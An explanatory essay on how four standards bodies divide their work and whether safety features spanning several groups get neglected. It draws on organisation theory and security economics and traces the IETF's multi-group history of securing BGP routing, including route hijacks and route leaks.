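# Standards Bodies' Structure and Its Effect on Safety-Critical Specifications

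## How four standards bodies divide their work

A standards body publishes technical specifications for others to implement. A specification sets out how a product, a file or a protocol (a set of rules by which machines exchange messages) must behave, in enough detail that companies working independently can build things that work together, such as email programs that open each other's messages. Four bodies write a large share of the rules for networked computing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the internet's own protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains standards for the web. Joint Technical Committee 1 of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC JTC 1) covers information technology in general. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) sets standards in many areas,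 including Wi-Fi.

Each body splits its work among groups with narrow remits. This lets experts focus on their own subject, but it may leave gaps, because no group may be responsible for writing a protection that needs the work of several. Since 2025 this concern has extended to AI agents, as standards bodies and companies have begun to write rules for them. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a person or organisation.

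Most specifications are voluntary, and companies follow them mainly because a product that cannot exchange data with other products is hard to sell. Bradner (1998), in *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures*, describes an internet that works through "voluntary adherence to open protocols". Governments add some pressure when they use IETF standards as benchmarks for procurement, as the civil society project CADE notes in *Internet Engineering Task Force*. Even so, publishing a protection does not ensure that anyone uses it. Do Not Track, a signal by which a browser could ask websites not to follow its user, failed partly because websites did not have to honor it. It also failed because the participants could not agree on what the term meant, according to Nottingham (2024) in *Are Internet Standards Competitive or Collaborative?*.

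A company can follow a specification without implementing all of it. IETF and W3C documents both use MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for an option, so a product can omit every protection marked MAY and still conform.

### The IETF

The IETF has no members. Anyone may join its mailing lists and meetings, and participants do not formally represent an employer. Its working groups each form around a specific problem and normally disband after solving it. When Bradner wrote the rules, the IETF had more than 100 working groups in eight areas, one of them security. One or two area directors manage each area. All the area directors and the IETF's chair form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves every IETF standard. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) advises the IESG on proposed working groups.

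A new group often begins with a Birds-of-a-Feather session, a meeting to find out whether a topic has enough support to justify a group. A topic normally gets one such session, and never more than two. If there is enough interest, an area director and a prospective chair negotiate a charter, which defines what the group may and may not work on. The IETF announces the proposal publicly, including to other standards organisations, and the IESG then approves it, asks for changes or rejects it.

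Bradner calls a working group's charter a contract between the group and the IETF, and groups treat it as one. The charter of the IETF group now revising these rules, *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, lists the permitted tasks and requires a new charter for anything further. The group's proposed replacement for the 1998 text, *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026), has the same title and was still a draft in July 2026.

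Before the IETF creates a working group, area directors consider a list of questions, several of which concern overlap, such as whether another working group or standards body already covers the topic. Bradner urges caution because "subdividing efforts often dilutes the available technical expertise". The charter should also discuss the work's expected effect on security. But the list does not include whether a related problem would be left without any group.

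A group makes decisions by rough consensus, a general sense of agreement that the chair judges. Agreement by 51% of the group is too little, and 99% is more than enough. To keep work moving, the chair may reject or defer a contribution that falls outside the charter. The rules therefore allow a chair to turn away someone who raises a problem that falls partly within another group's scope, and they do not require the chair to find a group to handle it.

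Once the group agrees on a draft, the IESG reviews it, and if the draft is meant to become a standard, the whole IETF has two weeks to comment. Bradner wanted review from outside the group because competent newcomers who do not know the internet's architectural history can reach "good working group consensus about a bad design". The area directors are responsible for making sure that the output of different groups fits together, but they are few, they are volunteers, and they also have to run the groups. Their responsibility is also limited to the IETF's own work. CADE describes a principle of protocol ownership under which the IETF accepts responsibility for every aspect of a protocol it takes on and does not try to control protocols outside its scope.

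### The W3C

The W3C's members are organisations that pay to belong. Each appoints a representative to an Advisory Committee, which reviews the W3C's plans and charters. A paid staff, called the Team, coordinates the work. The W3C's process rules set out these arrangements in *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023).

Working groups write the standards, which the W3C calls Recommendations. Their participants are member delegates, W3C staff and experts invited by the chair. The W3C wants these groups small, typically fewer than 15 people, all experts in the area the charter defines. If one grows too large to be effective, the W3C may split it into a small working group and an interest group, a forum for discussion that does not write standards. Anyone can join a community group to try out ideas, but these groups cannot issue W3C standards. The W3C had 188 of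 them open when it compiled its list, *Community Groups*.

A W3C charter typically runs for six months to two years and sets the group's scope. It must also name the groups its work depends on, inside and outside the W3C, and the groups that depend on it. Bradner's list of the parts of an IETF charter does not include these dependencies. The W3C Team drafts the charter with the members, whose representatives then have at least 28 days to review it. Since August 2025 the W3C (2025) has had a refinement phase before that review, so that disagreements come out earlier and drafters must answer comments.

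The W3C defines consensus as support from a substantial number of people with no sustained objection, which is stricter than the IETF's definition. Once the group has duly considered any dissent, the chair may still record a decision over it. A dissenter can then file a formal objection, which the Team tries to settle. If that fails, a W3C Council decides.

The W3C has a designated body for problems that cross group boundaries, the Technical Architecture Group (TAG). Under the 2023 rules, Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, has a seat for life, the Team appoints three people and the W3C's members elect eight. The W3C says part of the TAG's mission is to "help coordinate cross-technology architecture developments". TAG members also sit on the Council that hears formal objections, and the TAG may propose closing a group whose work it judges harmful to the web. But its coordinating role does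 not give it ownership of specifications, so if a protection needs new text in three documents, three working groups still have to write it.

### ISO/IEC JTC 1

ISO and IEC are federations of national standards organisations, which they call national bodies. They set up JTC 1 as a shared committee because information technology changed too quickly for their ordinary procedures, as ISO/IEC JTC 1 explains in its directives. One national body, the American National Standards Institute, houses JTC 1's secretariat. JTC 1 still follows the general directives that ISO and IEC publish for all their committees, together with a supplement for JTC 1 alone (ISO/IEC, 2024).

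ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) reports that 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part in the committee, which has over 500 standards in development. JTC 1 divides its work among subcommittees, including SC 42, which handles artificial intelligence. Each subcommittee has working groups that draft the standards. Companies take part through their national bodies.

A document passes through fixed stages, from a proposal for new work through a working draft and a committee draft to the draft and final draft of an international standard. National bodies vote at the proposal stage and again from the committee draft onwards. A simple majority of the participating national bodies that vote is enough for approval unless the directives set another threshold, and abstentions do not count. The same bodies decide on changes to a committee's scope.

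The ISO/IEC directives provide several ways to organize work that spans committees, including joint working groups and joint coordination groups. Such arrangements can produce a standard. For example, JTC 1's subcommittee on programming languages, the IEEE and the Open Group (an industry consortium) write the POSIX specification, a common interface for operating systems, through the Austin Group. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC1 Strategic Business Plan 2022* (2023) presents POSIX among the committee's achievements. However, a joint group exists only where the parent committees choose to create one. Liaisons, through which one committee follows another's work, are more common, and JTC 1 and its subcommittees have more than 400 of them.

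### The IEEE

The IEEE's standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), separates the people who write a standard from the people who vote on it. A standards committee oversees a field and sets up working groups to do the drafting. The committee must get each project approved through a project authorisation request, which states the scope. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a New Standards Committee examines these requests and the Standards Board decides whether to approve them. A project has up to four years unless the committee gets an extension.

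When the draft is ready, a balloting group forms to vote on it. Anyone with an interest may join after paying the fees for voting rights, but no single category of interest, such as producers or users, may hold more than a third of the seats. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote for or against must approve. A vote against counts only if it comes with comments. A Review Committee then checks that the working group followed the procedures, and the Standards Board makes the final decision.

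Once a draft reaches 75% approval in the ballot, comments in later rounds may address only text that has changed, text affected by those changes, or text under an unresolved objection. Other comments may be deferred to a future revision. This stops a vocal minority from reopening settled matters indefinitely, but someone who notices late that a draft fits badly with a related standard may have to wait a whole revision cycle for a fix.

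Two or more standards committees can run a project together under the procedures of one of them, the primary committee. Every draft must also be reviewed by editorial staff, by the Board of Governors if the standard includes open-source software, and by a registration authority if it assigns names or numbers. The IEEE SA list of these outside reviewers does not include one for security.

| | IETF | W3C | ISO/IEC JTC 1 | IEEE |
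|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Anyone, as an individual | Member organisations, staff and invited experts; anyone in community groups | National bodies and their experts | Anyone interested; voters pay fees |
| Who sets a group's scope | Area director and chair negotiate it, IESG approves | Team drafts it, members review it | The parent committee's national bodies | Standards committee proposes it, Standards Board approves |
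| Who can block a document | The IESG, or a group without rough consensus | The Council, if it upholds a formal objection | National bodies, if enough vote against | More than a quarter of those voting for or against, or the Standards Board |
| Who owns a problem that spans groups | No single group; area directors coordinate | No single group; the TAG helps to coordinate | A joint group, if the committees create one | Co-sponsoring committees, if the project request names them |

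### The claim under test

The last row of the table, on cross-cutting safety features, matters most for what follows. A cross-cutting safety feature is a protection (security, privacy or safety) that works only if specifications owned by two or more groups fit together. For example, an employee might sign in once to use mail, shared files and video calls, each of which runs on a different protocol maintained by a different group. If a thief takes the laptop and the employer cancels the login, the cancellation protects the firm only if all three protocols can transmit and enforce it. If the mail protocol cannot, the thief can keep reading mail even though every piece of software follows its specification.

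Such a feature can be neglected in three ways. Omission means the specification lacks the protection, as when the mail protocol has no message for a cancelled login. Deferral means the authors leave the protection to a later version, another group or the implementer. Non-adoption means the specification includes the protection but few people use it. The distinction matters because a standards body controls what goes into its documents but only influences what companies install.

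Nottingham, a long-standing participant in internet and web standards, reports that standards bodies have added increasingly elaborate cross-group reviews of security, privacy and similar concerns to catch what narrow groups miss. He also notes that the people who turn up first shape the result, a problem that reviews may not solve. Three router vendors who work well together, for example, will probably produce something that suits router vendors. Anyone harmed by the work who arrives later has to argue against an existing consensus, and members of neighbouring working groups are often in that position.

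None of this establishes that features spanning several groups do worse, since many protections that fall entirely within one group's remit have also come late or gone unused. The claim to be tested is that features spanning groups are omitted, deferred or left unadopted more often than comparable features within one group. The features need to be comparable because one that spans groups may also cost more to install or be harder to design, and either could explain a poor record even if the division of work had no effect.

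The structural explanation attributes neglect of a protection to how the standards body divides its work. It draws on Conway's law, the idea that a design comes to resemble the organisation that produced it. The main rival is the incentive explanation, which attributes neglect to who pays for a protection and who benefits from it. A network operator has little reason to buy equipment that mostly shields other people's customers, however many groups wrote the standard.

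## What organisation theory predicts

The structural explanation comes from the American computer scientist Melvin Conway, who argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that an organisation that designs a system is "constrained to produce designs which are copies" of its own communication structure. In a later note, Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article on the grounds that he had not proved this. He adds that the name "Conway's law" came from Fred Brooks, author of *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects.

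### Conway's argument

Conway's argument starts before any design exists. To divide the work, someone needs a rough idea of the system's parts, and each part then goes to a group. Each assignment narrows a group's scope and rules out any design that would need two groups to talk when they have no reason to, without anyone having considered and rejected that design.

He then compares two drawings. In the first, dots stand for the parts of the system and lines for the interfaces where two parts exchange something. In the second, dots stand for design groups and lines for communication between them. Every part has a group that designed it. If a line joins two parts, their designers must have agreed on how the parts connect, so a line also joins the two groups. If no line joins the parts, the groups had nothing to negotiate. The two drawings are identical where each part has its own group. Where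 one group designed several parts, the drawing of the organisation is a simplified version of the drawing of the system.

In one of Conway's examples, a research firm assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. In another, two military services ordered to develop a common weapon produced "a copy of their organization chart".

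The *Harvard Business Review* had a point, though. Conway conceded in a footnote that his claim about interfaces might be trivial, depending on what counts as a negotiation. He also offered a more substantive reading, that a group almost never compromises its own design to meet another group's needs unless it has to. This claim about behaviour is the one relevant to standards. In the stolen laptop case, the mail group could add a message for a cancelled login, but the work would mostly serve another group's feature.

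At most, Conway's law explains why connections between protocols are missing in general, and most pairs of protocols need no connection. It does not explain why safety in particular is neglected, because ordinary functions also span groups. Signing in once for mail, files and video calls takes as much agreement between groups as cancelling that login does. But users complain at once if signing in fails, whereas a missing cancellation goes unnoticed until a thief exploits it. Explaining the neglect of safety requires something like this difference in visibility as well as Conway's law.

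### Counting agreements

Conway noted that the number of possible communication paths in an organisation is about half the square of the number of people, so even a fairly small organisation has to restrict who talks to whom. The exact number for *k* groups is *k*(*k* − 1)/2.

Suppose that cancelling a login must work across five protocols (login, mail, files, video and calendar), each with its own group. If every pair of groups must agree on how, they need 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 agreements. If the login group owns the feature and appoints a liaison to each of the other four, it needs only four. With ten groups, the figures are 45 and nine. The difference matters more if one failed agreement is enough to make the feature fail. If each agreement independently has a 90% chance of being ready on time, all ten are ready about 35% of the time, and all four about 66%.

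The example is simplified. Few features need every pair of groups to agree, since some pairs, such as the calendar and video groups, may have nothing to settle. One shared document can also replace many separate agreements. The single owner may become a bottleneck or lack the authority to make the other groups act. For instance, a JTC 1 liaison cannot commit the other committee to anything. The count also excludes anything after publication, so it cannot predict whether anyone will install the feature.

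### How competent groups miss new connections

In Conway's account, groups fail to connect their parts because they do not talk. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes groups that talk regularly and still miss problems in how their parts connect. The paper distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the components fit together.

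Their main illustration is a company that makes large ceiling fans. It has separate groups for the motor, the blades and other parts, and over the years it learns which groups need to meet. The people who design the controls learn to ask about the motor's torque and to ignore what the motor is made of. Engineers who want a quieter fan learn to look first at the motor and its housing. These habits save time while the design is stable. A portable fan uses much the same parts, but the size of the motor, the size of the blade and the weight of the housing affect one another in new ways. The groups go on meeting as before, and may not discover that they are discussing the wrong things until the product fails. A carmaker had a similar problem in the 1970s, when its engineers designed a hood in a thinner, stronger steel. They used methods that had always worked with the old steel, although no one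 knew quite why, and the new hood vibrated with the engine.

Henderson and Clark studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Over two years they interviewed more than a hundred people and gathered costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986. The core technology barely changed, but the way the components fitted together changed four times, and each time a new entrant took the lead from the established firms. They chose the industry partly because it offered several such episodes, so the study illustrates the mechanism but gives weaker evidence of how common it is.

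An attack on a network can resemble the portable fan example. Each protocol still does what its specification requires, but the attacker combines two of them in a way that neither protocol's group considered. Members know from experience which neighbouring groups to consult, but they gained that experience before the attack existed. *Architectural knowledge generation* (2019), a follow-up to this line of work, infers that firms can renew their architectural knowledge by dissolving old boundaries and letting people learn more about neighbouring parts than their own tasks require.

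### Tests of the mirroring hypothesis

The mirroring hypothesis, the general form of Conway's claim, holds that ties between people, such as regular communication, a shared office or a common employer, match the technical dependencies in their work. Colfer and Baldwin's *The mirroring hypothesis* (2016) reviewed 142 studies of it, 68 on whether the match occurs and 74 on whether organisations perform better when it does.

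Fifty of the 68 studies concerned firms and industries. Of these, 35 (70%) found a strong match, 11 (22%) a partial one and four (8%) none. The other 18 concerned open collaborative projects, mostly open-source software. Of these, only five (28%) found a strong match, three a partial one and ten (56%) none.

The studies of firms' performance bear more directly on neglect. Ten describe firms that did badly after splitting their work into modules before they understood how the pieces depended on one another. Five describe what Colfer and Baldwin call a mirroring trap, in which a firm organised around its current design missed an innovation that cut across it. In 20 studies, people knew more about neighbouring parts than their own tasks required, and all of these organisations did well. That success rate is probably inflated, since scholars prefer to study successful firms, and successes in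 the sample outnumber failures by three to one. Colfer and Baldwin also had to sort the studies by their own judgement.

Standards bodies, like firms, can split their work too early. A charter fixes a group's boundaries at the start, when its members know least about which other protocols their work will interact with. A W3C charter lists dependencies, but only those that somebody has noticed.

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested whether different organisations build different designs for the same job. They paired open-source programs, written by scattered volunteers, with programs of the same type written by small teams, usually inside one company. They calculated each program's propagation cost, the share of files that a change to one file could affect on average, directly or through a chain of other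 files. In their six-part illustration, A depends on B and C, B on D, C on E, and E on F. If each part counts as depending on itself, 15 of the 36 possible direct and indirect links exist, so the propagation cost is 42%.

| Type of product | Open-source program | Propagation cost | Program from a close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
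| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

In all five product types, a change to one part could affect, on average, a smaller share of the open-source program than of its commercial counterpart. That would happen about 3% of the time if organisation made no difference. Gnumeric, the open-source program with the largest share, also had an unusually close-knit team, in which one person made almost 40% of the changes. But the sample is small, and because companies guard their code, MacCormack and colleagues sometimes had to use the first public release of a formerly commercial product. They also could not tell whether open-source programs have fewer connections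 because their developers seldom talk or because project leaders keep the parts separate on purpose, so that volunteers can work on one without learning the rest.

In the study, loosely connected people produced loosely connected designs, as the structural explanation requires. The study did not measure safety, however. Loose connection can improve safety, because a mistake in one part affects fewer others, and it reduces safety only where a protection depends on a connection that nobody made.

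Evidence linking organisational structure to software failure comes from Microsoft. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) examined 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) from Windows Vista, built from more than 50 million lines of code. For each binary they calculated eight organisational measures, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left, how far down the hierarchy its owner sat, and how many organisations had each made more than a tenth of the edits. They used these measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release.

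Of the binaries the model flagged, 86.2% were failure-prone, and it caught 84.0% of all failure-prone binaries. Five other models, each using a conventional measure of the code or its testing, did worse on both counts. The closest overall, based on how much the code had recently changed, scored 78.6% and 79.9%. A model based on test coverage scored 83.8% on the first measure but caught only 54.4% of the failure-prone binaries.

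The study is relevant here because several of its eight measures capture divided ownership. However, it covers one product from one company, and its measures could predict failures without causing them. For example, difficult code may attract engineers from many teams and also fail more often, whoever works on it. Nagappan and colleagues counted failures of all kinds, but a security feature that no one wrote would not appear in their count.

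### From firms to voluntary bodies

Microsoft can order two teams to cooperate, or merge them. No one at the IETF has that power over participants, whose employers pay them and may compete with one another. Voluntary projects have often been found to escape mirroring, so a standards body might escape it too.

Colfer and Baldwin attribute the escape to several working habits. Small temporary groups form around a problem. A few core contributors work across the whole program. Others coordinate without talking, because each can see the current state of the code, change it, test it and undo the change if it breaks something. The IETF has equivalents of the first two in its temporary working groups and in the people who take part in several groups at once.

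Coordinating through the work itself suits safety-critical specifications poorly. Colfer and Baldwin say that people can coordinate this way only when each can choose a good course without knowing what the others will do. Cross-cutting safety features don't meet that condition. Specifications also can't be tested as quickly as code, so two documents can contradict each other for years before anyone builds a product that needs both.

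Alliances and consortia of separate firms look more like standards bodies than open-source projects do, but Colfer and Baldwin found only 12 studies of them. Four tested for mirroring, and found one strong match and three partial ones. The other eight all describe firms that worked closely with one another and did well. These firms dealt with one another repeatedly, invested in the relationship, and wanted something that none could build alone, such as a military aircraft. Standards groups also meet repeatedly, but whether their members want a given protection that badly depends on their incentives.

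### The incentive explanation

In the best-known account, *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued that systems often fail because the people in a position to protect them do not bear the full consequences of failure. Their standard example is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money, while in Britain the burden of proof usually fell on the customer. British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, perhaps because their staff knew that complaints would not be taken seriously and grew careless.

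Economists call something a public good if people benefit whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a protection costs each network $10 to install, and each installation gives 100 networks a benefit of $1 each. One installation produces $100 in benefits, but the network that pays for it gets back only $1, so no network acting alone will pay. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups will generally fail to provide such goods unless someone compels the members or offers a private reward for contributing.

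Other protections benefit only those who install them, and only once enough others have done so. If each adopter gains 1 from every other adopter, at the same cost of 10, the first loses 10, the eleventh breaks even, and if all 100 adopt, each gains 89. Adoption sustains itself past the threshold, so any compulsion can be temporary, but the first adopters must accept an initial loss. Anderson and Moore point out that SSH, a protocol for logging in to distant computers securely, spread easily because a company could benefit from using it internally before other companies adopted it.

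Economists also distinguish protections by whose effort counts. Adding participants makes a system safer if security depends on everyone's total effort, but less safe if it depends on the most careless participant. Cancelling a stolen login depends on the most careless participant, because the thief needs only one service that ignores the cancellation.

### Where the predictions differ

Both explanations predict neglect when many groups must agree and early adopters lose money, so only cases with other combinations of these conditions can help distinguish between them.

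| Situation | Structural explanation | Incentive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One group owns the feature, but early adopters pay more than they gain | The specification appears about as promptly as the group's other work | The specification may appear, but few use it |
| Several groups must agree, and each adopter gains at once | Omission or deferral | Companies pay engineers to finish the work, and use spreads |
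| The body gives a scattered feature to one owner, and costs stay the same | The specification improves | Use barely changes |
| A government or large customer requires the feature, and the groups stay the same | Gaps between specifications persist | Use rises, and companies press the groups to close the gaps |
| Several groups must agree, and early adopters lose | Neglect | Neglect |

The form that neglect takes can also help distinguish the two explanations. A working group controls its text, so the structural explanation fits omission and deferral most naturally, and the incentive explanation fits non-adoption. But weak incentives can also lead to omission, because an engineer's employer pays for months of drafting and travel and may decline to do so for a protection that brings it little benefit. Poor communication can likewise lead to non-adoption, if a group that never hears from the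 people who would have to run its protocol designs something too expensive to install.

Mailing lists and minutes can sometimes show whether a protection was left out because of how the work was divided or because of members' incentives. The division of work is the likelier cause if engineers offered text for the protection and a chair ruled it out of scope. Incentives are the likelier cause if an operator said the feature would cost it money and help only its competitors. Silence is harder to interpret because nobody proposes a protection that no employer will fund or that falls outside every group's view.

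## Case history: securing internet routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, such as internet providers, universities and large companies. Engineers call each one an autonomous system (AS) and identify it by a number. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. Five IETF working groups have been responsible for parts of BGP's security, some in succession and some at the same time, so this one protocol provides several tests of the structural explanation.

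### Why networks accept false announcements

A BGP announcement pairs a block of addresses with a path, the list of networks the announcement has passed through. Each network that passes it on adds its number to the front. Suppose a hospital runs AS 10 and buys its connection from AS 20. The hospital announces its block with the path "10", AS 20 passes on "20 10", and AS 40 passes on "40 20 10" to AS 50. AS 50 can then send traffic for the hospital through AS 40. If it receives several routes to the same block, it chooses by its own policy. Most networks prefer routes through paying customers, then the shortest path.

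If AS 66, a customer of AS 50, announces the hospital's block as its own, AS 50 prefers the false route because it comes from a customer and its path, "66", is shorter than "40 20 10". AS 50 then sends the hospital's traffic to AS 66 and passes the false route to its neighbours. Murphy (2006) wrote in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis* that BGP has no internal mechanism against forged, altered or replayed data. Securing the connection between two neighbouring routers does not help, because the false route comes from a genuine neighbour.

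The first BGP specification, Lougheed and Rekhter's *A Border Gateway Protocol (BGP)* (1989), was published in the RFC series, which the IETF uses for its documents. It had no section on security, which RFCs were not yet required to discuss. The specification included a field that one router could use to prove its identity to another, but routers could leave it unused: "A value of zero indicates no BGP authentication." The field could confirm who a neighbour was, but not whether the neighbour's routes were true.

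Lougheed and Rekhter also had each router declare whether its neighbour was above it, below it or level with it in the hierarchy of networks. If the two declarations conflicted, the connection closed. Each entry in a path recorded whether the route had gone up, down or sideways. Later versions of BGP dropped these labels, and the IETF later spent more than a decade restoring something like them.

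### Rival designs and an unfinished list of requirements

Engineers had been working on BGP security since at least 1997, and by 2005 they had several competing designs. In S-BGP (Secure BGP), each network on the path signs the announcement, so a receiver can verify the path it took. In soBGP (secure origin BGP), networks publish signed statements of who may announce each address block and which networks connect to each other, and the receiver uses these to check whether the path is plausible. *SIDR Approach*, slides that Keyur Patel presented at an IETF meeting in March 2026, describes the two as different trade-offs between processing load and assurance.

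The IETF created the RPSEC group to agree on what any solution must do before anyone judged the designs. Tauber (2005), in *BGP Security*, told network operators that reaching agreement had proved harder than expected. Routing and security specialists were debating the requirements, but too few operators had joined them.

The group's last draft was Christian and Tauber (2008), *BGP Security Requirements*, which described four checks. Two were mandatory: the holder of an address block must have authorised the network that originates the route, and the first number in the path must belong to the neighbour that sent it. The other two were left for further study. They were whether the path exists in the network, which is roughly what soBGP checks, and whether the announcement travelled that path, which S-BGP checks. The draft expired without becoming an RFC.

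Meanwhile the IESG had announced a second group, Secure Inter-Domain Routing (SIDR), in *WG Action* (2006). According to Patel's slides, its founders chose to form a new group partly because IDR, the group that maintains BGP, was busy and slow. IDR required multiple implementations before publication. SIDR's early designs kept their security data outside BGP, so SIDR could do much of its work without IDR.

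SIDR could not choose its own requirements, however. Its charter, the IETF's *Secure Inter-Domain Routing (sidr)* (2008), allowed it to build only mechanisms that met requirements RPSEC had agreed on. RPSEC had agreed on requirements for origins but not for paths, so SIDR worked on origins while it waited for the rest. In November 2008 Geoff Huston (2008), one of SIDR's chairs, wrote that the question of path requirements had been outstanding for years and that he did not want SIDR to repeat the whole RPSEC debate. In the same exchange his co-chair, Sandra Murphy, explained that nobody in RPSEC denied that paths needed more protection, but members could not agree on exactly what to require.

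This is a clear case of deferral, which a charter made official. The division of work probably did not cause the disagreement, since engineers who differ over cost and assurance would differ inside one group too. But it did prevent a group with working designs from settling the question. A draft of *Threat Model for BGP Path Security* (Kent and Chi, 2013) records that by April 2011 a new charter had given path checking to SIDR directly. SIDR published its own path requirements in *Security Requirements for BGP Path Validation* (Ward, 2014). Its path-signing protocol, BGPsec, became RFC 8205 in 2017, and *BGPsec Design Choices and Summary of Supporting Discussions* (Sriram, 2018) records the reasoning behind it. SIDR could not start on paths for about the first five of the eleven years between its creation and that RFC.

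### What a forged path gets past

SIDR's first product was the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of certificates that ties each block of addresses to its holder. Regional registries already hand out the addresses, so they issue the certificates too. The holder of a block signs a route origin authorisation (ROA), which names the networks that may announce the block. Separate servers download and check these ROAs and supply routers with the results. In origin validation, a router compares each announcement with those results and marks it valid, invalid or, where no ROA covers the block, not found.

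Origin validation stops the simple hijack. The hospital's ROA names only AS 10, so AS 50 marks the route "66" invalid and drops it.

The attacker can then announce "66 10", as though AS 66 connected directly to the hospital. The origin, the last number in the path, is now correct, so AS 50 marks the route valid. The false path is still shorter than "40 20 10" and still comes from a customer, so AS 50 sends the traffic to AS 66 as before. The attack is slightly less effective, because a network that has its own two-step route may now keep that route. Participants on SIDR's mailing list pointed out this weakness in 2008.

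BGPsec closes the gap with a chain of signatures. The hospital signs a statement that it handed the route to AS 20, AS 20 signs that it handed it to AS 40, and so on. AS 66 has no statement from the hospital naming it, so it cannot build the chain. But it can still send "66 10" as an ordinary unsigned announcement. AS 50 can block that only by rejecting unsigned announcements, which would cut it off from most of the internet as long as most networks do not sign.

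Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) takes the other approach, which RPSEC had set aside, and checks whether a path is plausible. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers in the RPKI. A route that reaches AS 50 from a customer should have passed only from customers to their providers. The hospital lists only AS 20, so AS 50 rejects "66 10". If the attacker tries "66 20 10" instead, AS 50 also rejects this path if AS 20 has published its list. Otherwise, the check is inconclusive and AS 50 will normally accept the route.

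ASPA belongs to a fifth group, SIDR Operations (SIDROPS), and is still unfinished. According to the March minutes (IETF, 2026), the ASPA drafts were ready for the group's final review. *SIDR Operations (sidrops) Internet Drafts* lists version 25 of the verification draft, dated April 2026. At the IETF's July meeting, the group was still coordinating the documents, and one participant reported unexpected behaviour in some implementations.

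### The route leak and its five homes

In a route leak, a network passes on a genuine route that it should have kept to itself. Suppose a retailer, AS 70, buys connections from both AS 20 and AS 50. AS 20 gives the retailer the route "20 10" to reach the hospital. Through a configuration error, the retailer passes the route to AS 50, which receives "70 20 10". AS 50 prefers routes through customers, so it sends its traffic for the hospital through the retailer, whose line may be far too small to carry it.

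Everything in that announcement is true. SIDR's final charter, the IETF's *Concluded WG Secure Inter-Domain Routing (sidr)*, covers two questions, whether a network may originate an address block and whether the path shown is the one the announcement travelled. The answer to both is yes for the leaked route, so origin validation and BGPsec both accept it. According to Patel's slides, RPSEC, which preceded SIDR, never got as far as considering whether routes respected networks' policies.

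SIDR's participants had been discussing leaks since at least 2011, according to *Design Discussion of Route Leaks Solution Methods* (Sriram, 2023). The dispute became public in February 2012, after an incident that network operators discussed on their North American mailing list. Danny McPherson, a network security specialist, blamed SIDR's charter, arguing that the group's threat model was limited to the charter's wording and so excluded an accident that happens all the time. Bellovin (2012), SIDR's technical adviser, replied that everyone working on BGPsec considered leaks serious: "Give us an actionable definition and we'll try to build a defense."

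At a SIDR meeting that month, participants could recognise a leak in a diagram but found no way to identify one from the information in BGP. Sandy Murphy explained in a draft message to IDR, written in March, that the proposed fixes would add information to announcements and restrict where a neighbour could send them, a choice BGP had always left to each network. Participants agreed that it was unwise to create new behaviour in a protocol as part of a security fix, and they wanted IDR involved.

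On 26 March she took the problem to IDR's meeting in Paris. Her slides, Murphy (2012), *Setting Stage*, contain nine network diagrams, each headed with the question of whether it shows a leak. A list of open questions follows, ending with "Where does the work get done?" On the final slide, she asks IDR to work with SIDR to define the problem, devise a solution and secure it.

IDR passed the problem to GROW, whose 2011 IETF charter covers operational problems with BGP. In November, Morrow (2012) wrote to the group that SIDR had come up "a bit stymied" and that IDR wanted GROW to decide what a leak was, whether operators cared, and whether the IETF should act. If GROW answered yes, IDR would consider changing BGP, and SIDR would then secure whatever IDR had added. Morrow also asked whether one leak draft's authors wanted to take it to SIDR, IDR, GROW or "other".

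A month later Amante and Osterweil (2012) refiled that draft under GROW's name, as *Route Leaks & MITM Attacks Against BGPSEC*. It describes how an attacker could use a leak to get around BGPsec. Another engineer, Brian Dickson, had written drafts that defined route leaks, set out requirements and proposed a solution. The solution draft expired in 2012.

*Threat Model for BGP Path Security* (Kent and Chi, 2014) formally excluded route leaks because BGP's rules do not forbid them, no RFC defined the term, and the SIDR charter did not cover them. Kent and Chi added that the document should change if the charter did and a definition appeared. Their own glossary, however, contains a serviceable definition. An IETF security reviewer had remarked on an earlier version that whole classes of attack seemed to be out of scope even though they affected the document's goals.

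Work resumed in two parts after GROW met in Toronto in 2014. Sriram (2014) split his draft on leaks, sending the definition to GROW and the solution to IDR and then SIDR. *Route Leak Problem Definition* (Sriram, 2015) set out GROW's draft definition, which became RFC 7908 in 2016. The RFC defines a leak as the propagation of announcements "beyond their intended scope". Sriram and Montgomery (2015) submitted the solution to IDR and SIDR together in *Methods for Detection and Mitigation of BGP Route Leaks*. By 2017 IDR had two competing approaches, and Hares (2017), one of its chairs, asked their authors to combine them.

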